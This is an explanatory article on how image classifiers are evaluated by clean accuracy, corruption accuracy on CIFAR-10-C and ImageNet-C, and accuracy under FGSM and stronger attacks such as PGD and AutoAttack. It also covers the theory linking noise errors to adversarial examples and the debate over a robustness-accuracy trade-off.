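# Clean accuracy, corruption accuracy and single-step attack accuracy: what each shows about an image classifier

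## The three measurements and why they are reported together

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (the parameters) come from training on labelled examples. Researchers evaluate a network on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures not used in training. Two common collections are CIFAR-10, which has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

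Image classifiers are usually graded by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures they label correctly. Those pictures mostly come from the same sources as the training pictures and look much like them, so clean accuracy shows little about how a classifier handles pictures that look different. In daily use, cameras go out of focus, lenses frost over, and compression leaves visible blocks. Sometimes people also alter pictures on purpose to make the classifier get them wrong. Studies of robustness, meaning how well accuracy holds up when the input changes, therefore often report two more numbers. Corruption accuracy is measured on pictures that a program has degraded with noise, blur, weather effects or compression. Single-step attack accuracy is measured on pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a quick calculation that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction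 that raises the network's error.

### What each score measures

Write f for the classifier, x for a picture, y for its true label and D for the population of pictures that the test set samples. Clean accuracy, which some papers call standard accuracy, is the probability that the classifier is right about an unmodified picture:

clean accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ], for (x, y) from D

Researchers estimate accuracy from the share of test pictures a network classifies correctly. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures and a true accuracy of 95%, the random selection of pictures shifts the measured accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points either way, so a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points is weak evidence that one network is better than another.

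A common corruption is a degradation that nobody has aimed at the classifier: noise, fog, a shaken camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed scoring classifiers on a whole set C of such corruptions and taking the average:

corruption accuracy = average over c in C of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

Here c(x) is the picture x after corruption c. Their definition weights each corruption by approximately how often it occurs in the real world, but their test sets count every corruption equally, snow as much as JPEG compression. Equal weighting suits a general benchmark, but it doesn't match the conditions of any particular camera, such as a warehouse scanner that is never exposed to snow.

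Adversarial accuracy replaces the average with a worst case. Let δ be a change to the picture and ε a limit on its size. A picture now counts as correct only if no permitted change fools the classifier:

adversarial accuracy = P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this per-picture definition for its public leaderboard of robust models. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead wrote the worst case with the minimum over δ outside the probability. Read literally, that version applies a single δ to all pictures, so its adversary is much weaker than one who can choose a different δ for each picture.

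The bars around δ denote its size. Most studies measure this with the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, so each of a pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. RobustBench uses a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. Another common measure is Euclidean length (ℓ2), with a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Researchers pick limits small enough that the image's true label should not change.

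The condition "for every δ" is hard to check. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may change by any whole step from −8 to +8, there are as many as 17 to the power 3,072 permitted changes, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Some methods are more efficient than trying every change, but Croce and colleagues point out that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice makes it infeasible for large ones. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches for some δ that makes the classifier wrong. If the attack finds one, the picture fails the definition, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy, and how tight the bound is depends on how thoroughly the attack searched. Certified methods prove lower bounds, though these are often well below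 the true value.

### How FGSM works

A network learns by reducing a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The same procedure, backpropagation, also yields the gradient with respect to the picture, ∇ₓL, which gives the effect on the loss of brightening or darkening each pixel value a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned that gradient into an attack. For a small change δ the loss is roughly linear:

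L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL

The last term is a sum with one entry for each pixel value. If no value may move by more than ε, each entry is largest when the pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. Hence the formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The single-step attack raises each pixel value with a positive loss gradient by ε and lowers each one with a negative gradient by ε. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

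Changes too small to see can greatly alter a model's output because their effects add up across the inputs. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have an average magnitude m, the attack shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size per pixel has no such effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues called noise very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples for the same reason.

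For a truly linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the limit. The 2014 paper applies FGSM to logistic regression, a simple linear method, on handwritten 3s and 7s from the MNIST digit collection. The classifier got 1.6% of the clean digits wrong. After FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, it got 99% wrong.

A deep network is only piecewise linear. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss at x and takes a single step of size ε. If the gradient changes along the way, the step may end far from the point of highest loss. The attack was still strong enough against the networks of its day. In the same MNIST setting, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) warns that FGSM was "designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal", and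 its successors were developed for that reason.

### PGD and AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the obvious repair. In place of one big step it takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step takes it outside the limit. Under the maximum norm, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of the original. Runs usually start from a random point inside the permitted region, and an attacker can repeat them from several starting points.

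Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They also used it for adversarial training, in which the network trains on pictures altered by an attack that is recomputed as the network learns. One CIFAR-10 network they trained this way, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The network and the limit ε were the same each time, so its apparent robustness fell by about ten points only because the search was more thorough.

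Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a longer search would not lower accuracy much further, at least if the attack used only gradients. When they restarted PGD 100,000 times around single test pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for their own network, but it is less safe for networks in general. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size, which can be chosen badly, and to its usual loss, cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the true label approaches 100%. Computers round numbers that small to exactly zero, and the attack then has no direction to follow.

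Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with nothing left for the user to tune:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that begins with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, going back each time to the best point so far;
- the same method on a different loss, one that depends on the ratio between gaps in the network's raw output scores, so that merely scaling those scores up cannot flatten it. It runs against nine wrong classes in turn;
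- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts a picture as correct only if all four of its attacks fail on it. It reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues from 87.14% on clean images to 44.04%, not far below the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD. Croce and Hein proposed the ensemble as the minimal test for any new defence. RobustBench adopted it as its standard evaluation and also reports results from any outside attack that lowers accuracy further.

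*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes gradient masking as when a network's gradients are no use for finding adversarial examples, although misclassified images still exist close to the original. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail even though the network is still vulnerable, and the resulting high accuracy under attack creates the false sense of security named in the title of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

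### How CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are built

Corruption accuracy is measured on a fixed, shared set of corrupted images, so it requires no search for perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich created one such set, ImageNet-C, from the ImageNet validation images. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption, grouped into four families, and applied each type at five levels of severity, producing 75 corrupted copies of every image. CIFAR-10-C is the version made from CIFAR-10.

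| Family | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most corruption types imitate a known cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur happens when the camera moves quickly towards an object. Severity ranges from barely noticeable to ruinous. Where possible, the programs also vary the corruption within a severity level, so each picture has its own fog cloud. ImageNet-C stores its pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even a picture in the Gaussian noise folder has a trace of compression.

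The corruption sets are for testing only. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to state it clearly if they do, because a network trained on the test corruptions will look more robust than it is. For tuning, they provide four extra types, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. An average over all 19 types is not comparable with an average over the benchmark's standard 15, even for the same network, so a corruption accuracy is hard to use without a list of the corruptions it covers.

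In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported that results on 32-by-32 pictures did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. They gave no figures, and a 2019 version replaced the paper, but the remark is a reason not to treat a CIFAR-10-C score as a small-scale ImageNet-C score.

Studies on CIFAR-10-C usually give the plain average: accuracy over all types and severities, as on the RobustBench leaderboard. On ImageNet-C the customary figure is the mean corruption error (mCE), which works with errors and adjusts for difficulty. Let E(s, c) be the share of pictures that a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error for c compares the network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

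CE(c) = [ sum over s of E(s, c) ] ÷ [ sum over s of E(s, c) for AlexNet ]

The mCE is the average of the 15 CE values, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Because each CE divides the network's error by AlexNet's, easy corruptions weigh more in the mCE than in a plain average of error rates. If AlexNet gets 90% wrong under one corruption and 45% under another, a network with an error rate nine percentage points lower on both has a CE of 90% on the first and 80% on the second. Two networks that are close on one measure can therefore rank in the opposite order on the other.

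Relative mCE asks a different thing, namely how much a network loses when the pictures get worse. It subtracts the clean error first:

relative CE(c) = [ sum over s of ( E(s, c) − E_clean ) ] ÷ [ the same sum for AlexNet ]

The final figure is again an average over the 15 corruption types. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. So it makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but its error rises more from its own clean level. DenseNet-121 is slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean pictures, with 25.6% error, but better on both corruption measures, with an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8. Anyone choosing between the two by clean accuracy alone would pick ResNet-50, which does worse on corrupted pictures.

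### Why papers print all three

The three scores cover different situations. Clean accuracy measures performance on ordinary pictures like those in training. Corruption accuracy measures average performance on pictures degraded by bad conditions, without an attacker. The FGSM score roughly estimates performance in the worst case, where an attacker has chosen the change to do harm. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025), for instance, evaluates a new training method on clean pictures, under attacks and under common corruptions.

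FGSM is used for the third measurement mostly because it needs little computation. Building the altered picture takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, and classifying it takes another forward pass. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recommends FGSM for tasks that need many adversarial examples, because it needs only one backpropagation step. Corruption accuracy takes 75 forward passes per picture. AutoAttack needs far more computation than either. Its two PGD variants run 100 steps for the cross-entropy loss and 100 for each of nine target classes, so a picture still classified correctly after both has required about 1,000 forward and backward passes before the other two attacks begin.

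FGSM has stayed in use long after stronger attacks appeared. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, calls it the most widely used adversarial evaluation method, while *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used. An attack's popularity does not affect how tight a bound it gives on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that evaluations with FGSM alone are not fully reliable, and Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues say the same about single-step attacks on robustly trained models.

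A low FGSM score is enough to show that a classifier is not robust to small changes, because every failure is an actual misclassified picture within the limit. A high score still needs to be checked with PGD or AutoAttack. Even a perfect score against those attacks would cover only small changes under one measure of size, a kind of robustness that Croce and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient.

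### Clean accuracy gets into the other two scores

The three numbers are related. Other things equal, a network that recognises more clean pictures will also recognise more foggy ones, so a rise in corruption accuracy may reflect a better classifier in general, with no special resistance to corruption. Adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because δ = 0 is a permitted change and a picture that the network already gets wrong can never count as correct. This limit is not guaranteed to hold for accuracy under FGSM, which always takes its full step.

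Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use two hypothetical models to illustrate the problem. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, whose pictures differ from the standard ones in some systematic way. The second has 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two sets, while the first model's drops by only 5. Taori and colleagues would therefore call the first model more robust.

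Ranking models by the drop in accuracy alone also fails. A program that labels every image "frog" scores 10% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 10% in fog and 10% under any attack, so its drop is zero. Relative mCE has the same problem because it is also computed from the drop.

Taori and colleagues instead compare each model with what its clean accuracy would lead one to expect. They take a large group of standard models, trained without any special robustness technique, plot accuracy on the shifted set against accuracy on the standard set, and fit a trend. They do the fitting on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p by the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and so stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The fitted curve is β. It takes a clean accuracy and returns the shifted accuracy of a typical standard model at that level. Effective robustness is the distance from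 the curve:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted set. Suppose, to continue the example with invented values, that the curve gives 69% for a model with 80% clean accuracy and 83% for one with 90%. The first model then has ρ = +6 points and the second ρ = −7. The definition works for any shifted test set, corrupted pictures included, although Taori and colleagues' main interest was in photographs that nobody had edited. It does depend on the group of standard models behind β, and a different group can give the same network a different ρ.

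A positive ρ is no proof that a technique is worth having. It might lower accuracy on both test sets and still leave the model above the curve. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, a before-and-after comparison of a model f with its modified version f′:

τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A technique is useful only if both values are positive, meaning that the modified model classifies shifted images more accurately than it did before, and more accurately than its clean accuracy alone would predict.

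The three scores still do not give a single ranking. In the table below, each of three imaginary CIFAR-10 networks leads on one score. Network R's clean accuracy is more than ten points below P's, but its corruption accuracy is higher. Q loses the least accuracy between clean and corrupted pictures, 7.7 points, but its accuracy under FGSM is only half of R's. R's lead under FGSM is provisional until someone runs a stronger attack.

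| Invented example | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy (15 types) | FGSM accuracy (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | **95.6%** | 73.1% | 14.2% |
| Network Q | 94.1% | **86.4%** | 27.5% |
| Network R | 85.2% | 76.8% | **55.3%** |

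## What theory says about how the three scores are linked

Corruption accuracy and adversarial accuracy both depend on where a classifier makes its mistakes. Suppose it labels a clean picture correctly. The altered versions of that picture that it gets wrong form the error set. Random noise moves the picture to a random point nearby, so accuracy in noise depends on how much of the neighbourhood the error set fills. An attack searches for the closest wrong version, so adversarial accuracy depends on how close the error set is to the picture. An error set can be large but far away, or tiny but very close, so in general neither score determines the other. For a linear classifier, though, an exact formula connects them.

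### Noise and attacks on a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x + b, and chooses the class by its sign. The boundary between the classes is flat, so the error set is everything on the far side of it, which is called a half-space. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this geometry to connect noise with attacks.

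Let d be the Euclidean distance from a clean picture to the boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate in noise, μ, is the chance that this number exceeds d:

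μ = P[ σZ > d ] = Φ(−d/σ)

Here Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(t) is the probability that Z falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose the classifier gets 1% of noisy versions of an image wrong at σ = 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest mistake is 2.33σ, or 0.23, away. The noise has a typical length of σ√n for n pixel values. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, that is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest mistake. For three pixel values, it would be 0.17, less than that distance. High-dimensional noise is spread over thousands of directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary.

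A distance of 0.23 is well below the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5 for attacks on CIFAR-10. For the nearest mistake to be 0.5 away, the classifier's error rate in the same noise would have to fall to Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million. A linear classifier that was right on 99.9% of the noisy copies of every test picture would still have an adversarial accuracy of zero at that limit. If all the weights have the same magnitude, an attack at a Euclidean distance of 0.23 changes each pixel value by only 0.0042, roughly one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

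### The isoperimetric inequality

Neural networks are not linear, but a classical theorem about Gaussian noise covers any classifier at all. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality compares error sets that noise hits equally often. If each set grows by taking in every point within distance t, the half-space grows least, as measured by the probability that noise lands in the enlarged set. For a noisy picture x′ and an error set E:

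P[ d(x′, E) ≤ t ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ )

Now let t be the median distance m from a noisy picture to its nearest mistake. The left side is then one half, so the expression inside Φ on the right cannot be positive. For any error rate below one half this gives

m ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The right-hand side is the same as the formula for a linear classifier. If a classifier of any kind misclassifies 1% of images under noise with σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance of 0.23 of an image it misclassifies.

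The theorem is about noisy pictures and proves nothing about the clean picture to which the noise is added. A classifier could be right about everything within distance 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 picture and wrong about everything beyond. About 1% of noisy versions at σ = 0.1 would then be misclassified, and a typical noisy version would be about 0.17 from the nearest error, which satisfies the inequality, but the clean picture would be 5.71 from the nearest error. Conversely, part of the error set can lie very close to the clean picture but be so small that noise almost never lands in it.

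The theorem does not cover fog and blur because they do not scatter pictures in a Gaussian cloud. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, and fog reduces contrast across the whole image. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noise but reduced it on fog and contrast changes, so a proof about noise cannot be treated as a proof about corruption accuracy as a whole. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) also uses isoperimetric arguments, but applies them to networks with random weights.

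### How closely real networks follow the formula

To test the linear prediction, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which a network had a 1% error rate on each test picture, then used PGD to estimate the distance d to the nearest mistake. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most pictures lay close to the predicted line, d = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with mistakes further away than the formula predicts. PGD can miss the nearest mistake, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

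The fit is looser for single pictures. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier answered "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which predicts a poodle mistake at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. When the attack could target any wrong class, it found the answer "indri" at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the paper gives an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 and a predicted distance of 0.081. The formula gives 0.115 for that rate, and 0.081 would fit a rate of 2.1%, so either the paper's rate or its distance is probably a misprint. PGD found the mistake at 0.159.

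Ford and colleagues also attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and compared the median distance with the isoperimetric limit. All five networks were close to it. If PGD's distances are accurate, a network can gain little more robustness on noisy pictures unless it also makes fewer mistakes in noise. For the same reason, Ford and colleagues used accuracy in noise to check published defences.

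The MNIST digits are an exception. An adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resists small changes, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. In pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, it scored 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The network seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either ink or background. A threshold at 0.5 would remove any change smaller than 0.5 to a pure black or white pixel, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 would push about 5% of such pixels past the threshold. A network can therefore reach high adversarial accuracy by a method that does not help in noise.

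### Why FGSM is exact for a linear model and fails on a curved one

With two classes, the label y is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier is right when the margin y(w · x + b) is positive. Adding a change δ to the image x changes the margin by the sum of y·wᵢ·δᵢ over all pixel values. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, that sum is lowest when δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ) for every pixel value.

FGSM makes this choice. Although the logistic loss is a curved function of the margin, it always falls as the margin rises. Its gradient with respect to the picture is therefore a negative multiple of y·w, so the signs match those above. The guarantee does not hold with more than two classes because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a single change usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once.

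In a deep network the gradient itself changes along the way. The next term of the Taylor expansion shows the effect:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient at x, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. FGSM uses g and ignores H. If s is the vector of the gradient's signs and ‖g‖₁ the sum of its absolute values, the loss after a full step is approximately

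L(x + εs) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs

When sᵀHs is negative, the loss curves downwards along the step. It peaks at a step size of ‖g‖₁ / |sᵀHs| and returns to its starting level at twice that size. Because the curvature term grows with the square of the step size, halving the step cuts that term to a quarter but only halves the linear term, which raises the loss. PGD benefits from this by taking small steps.

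In an invented example with one pixel value and two classes, the loss is L(δ) = 0.5 + 12δ − 120δ², with ε = 0.1. This loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label, so the network is wrong whenever the loss exceeds 0.69.

| Change δ | Loss | Probability of true label | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 61% | right |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 45% | wrong |
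| 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% | right |

At δ = 0 the slope is +12, so FGSM jumps to δ = 0.1. The linear estimate of the loss there is 1.7, but the actual loss is 0.5 and the network still classifies the picture correctly. With two steps of 0.05, the first reaches the peak of the loss, where the network is wrong, and the second doesn't move because the slope there is zero. If the loss had this shape around most test pictures, accuracy would be high under FGSM and low under PGD. Adversarial training with single-step attacks sometimes produces such networks, a failure that researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

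Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this idea on the linear pieces that make up a network, and found that the network switches between pieces more often along the FGSM direction than along random directions. This contradicts the assumption that a picture and its FGSM version lie on the same piece. It does not show how sharply the network bends between pieces, so FGSM may still find a damaging direction. Ford and colleagues' formula relies on a weaker assumption, that the decision boundary is roughly flat near the picture.

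### The case that clean and adversarial accuracy must conflict

The formulas so far begin with a picture that the classifier gets right, so they leave out clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that for some data high clean accuracy rules out high adversarial accuracy. Their proof uses an artificial task with two kinds of feature:

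- one strong feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) with probability p, say 95%, and to its opposite otherwise;
- k weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

A weak feature alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but if η = 3/√k, the sign of the weak features' average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is only 0.03. An attacker who can shift every feature by ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from ηy to −ηy, which makes the sign of their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift is small compared with the strong feature's value of ±1.

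A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean error of at most e has an adversarial accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p). With p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The limit holds because attacked examples look like natural ones. When an attack reverses the weak features of an example whose strong feature is correct, the result looks just like a natural example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such natural examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% clean error can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It gives the attacked copies the same labels, but because they come from the opposite class, those labels are right only where the classifier gets the natural examples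 wrong. It therefore classifies correctly at most a fifth of the attacked examples with a correct strong feature. These make up 95% of the data, so that is at most 19% of all examples. The remaining cases do not raise the limit. The argument does not depend on the type of classifier or the amount of training data.

### The reply that image classes are far enough apart

In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the two classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether classes of real pictures also overlap by measuring the maximum-norm distance from each training picture to the nearest one of another class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the attack limit of 0.031 (8/255). On SVHN, a collection of house-number pictures, it was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy pictures.

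If any two pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect accuracy under every attack smaller than r. It assigns each picture to the class with the closest member. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a frog by less than r. The altered picture is less than r from the frog class and more than 2r − r = r from every other class, so the classifier still answers "frog". For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the attack limit is 8 steps.

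Both theorems are correct, and the dispute is over which theorem's data resemble photographs. Even in the two-feature model, the conflict depends on the size of the attack. If ε is a tenth of η, the average of the weak features still gives the right label 99.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seen in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

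Yang and colleagues measured only pictures in existing collections, and they acknowledge that two classes might come closer among pictures nobody has sampled. The ideal classifier also knows every possible member of each class, while a practical version has only the training set. A new frog may therefore lie closer to some training ship than to any training frog, even if all the ships are more than 0.2 away. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that networks might rely on fragile features even if a perfect classifier existed for a given benchmark.

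Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, extended the reply to random changes. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on uniform noise of up to 27/255, the largest amount that keeps images from different classes from overlapping. Among the networks they trained, the one trained with light noise of up to 0.01 per pixel value had the best clean accuracy. The gain was small, but it is a counterexample to the idea that robustness to noise always lowers clean accuracy.

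### Why a robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn

The networks Yang and colleagues trained fell far short of the ideal. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% under a 10-step PGD attack, while an adversarially trained one had 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network reached about 93% under attack on its training pictures, so its resistance carried over only partly to new pictures. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap but did not close it.

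Lack of data may be part of the problem. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates an earlier theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that, for a simple Gaussian task with n input values, robust learning needs about √n / log n times as many examples as ordinary learning. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, this factor is roughly seven, ignoring unknown constants.

With too little data, adversarial training can even lower adversarial accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for a linear task with one feature that determines the class and many features of pure noise. The attack changes only the informative feature, so during training that feature looks weaker than it is. With fewer examples than features, the classifier then relies more on noise that happens to separate the training examples. Its clean and adversarial errors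 both rise, although a classifier that is perfect on both exists. In the paper's experiments on small subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training also lowered accuracy against an attack that places a 2 × 2 black mask on the picture.

Network size is another possible obstacle. A robust classifier exists when the classes are separated, but *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network may need a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension to come close to that classifier's performance on new data. This holds even when a flat boundary separates the classes and ordinary classification is easy. If the images lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number is exponential in k instead. These are worst-case results, and real photographs may require fewer parameters.

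Fitting the training pictures robustly takes far fewer parameters. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) shows that the number needed depends on the ratio of the attack's size to half the distance between classes. For very small ratios, robustness needs no extra parameters, up to constants and logarithmic factors, but the proof covers only ratios up to about one in 14 million for a training set the size of CIFAR-10. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 has a ratio of about 0.3 in the maximum norm. For that ratio in Euclidean distance, the paper's lower bound requires only about 280 units in the first hidden layer for some datasets. These bounds do not cover new pictures.

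Work from 2026 has refined both sides of the argument without settling it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that on some Gaussian data adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited examples. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, show that for two classes whose densities cross cleanly, the best robust boundary stays within a constant times √ε of the boundary with the best clean accuracy, or within a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth. They attribute the conflict to classifiers that are too simple, and describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as one about linear classifiers, although the theorem covers all classifiers. The results are compatible, because Morris and colleagues' limit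 is informative when ε is small for the data, while the two-feature proof requires ε to be at least 2η.

Morris and colleagues' limit concerns the position of the boundary, and the accuracy lost depends on how many pictures lie between the old boundary and the new one. Their guarantee for finite data also requires at least ε to the power −1.5n examples. With ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, that number has nearly 7,000 digits, so the guarantee is of little use for training on CIFAR-10. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites Tsipras and colleagues first when it explains the trade-off, and the shortfall remains large in practice. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a CIFAR-10 network trained over a range of attack sizes scored 94.2% on clean pictures, 69.4% at ε = 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255, although class separation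 would still permit a perfect score at 27/255.

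## Training experiments: how corruption accuracy moves when a model is changed

The isoperimetric theorem relates attacks to Gaussian noise but does not cover fog, blur or compression, so only experiments can show how a change in training affects accuracy on those. The usual experiment compares networks trained in different ways, for example with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training has produced the most contradictory results.

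### Conflicting results on adversarial training

Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary network. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found the opposite on ImageNet-C, where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% and an ordinary one 39.2%. For the larger ResNet-152, the scores were 35.0% and 45.0%. Laugros and colleagues had concluded in 2019 that adversarial robustness and corruption robustness are independent.

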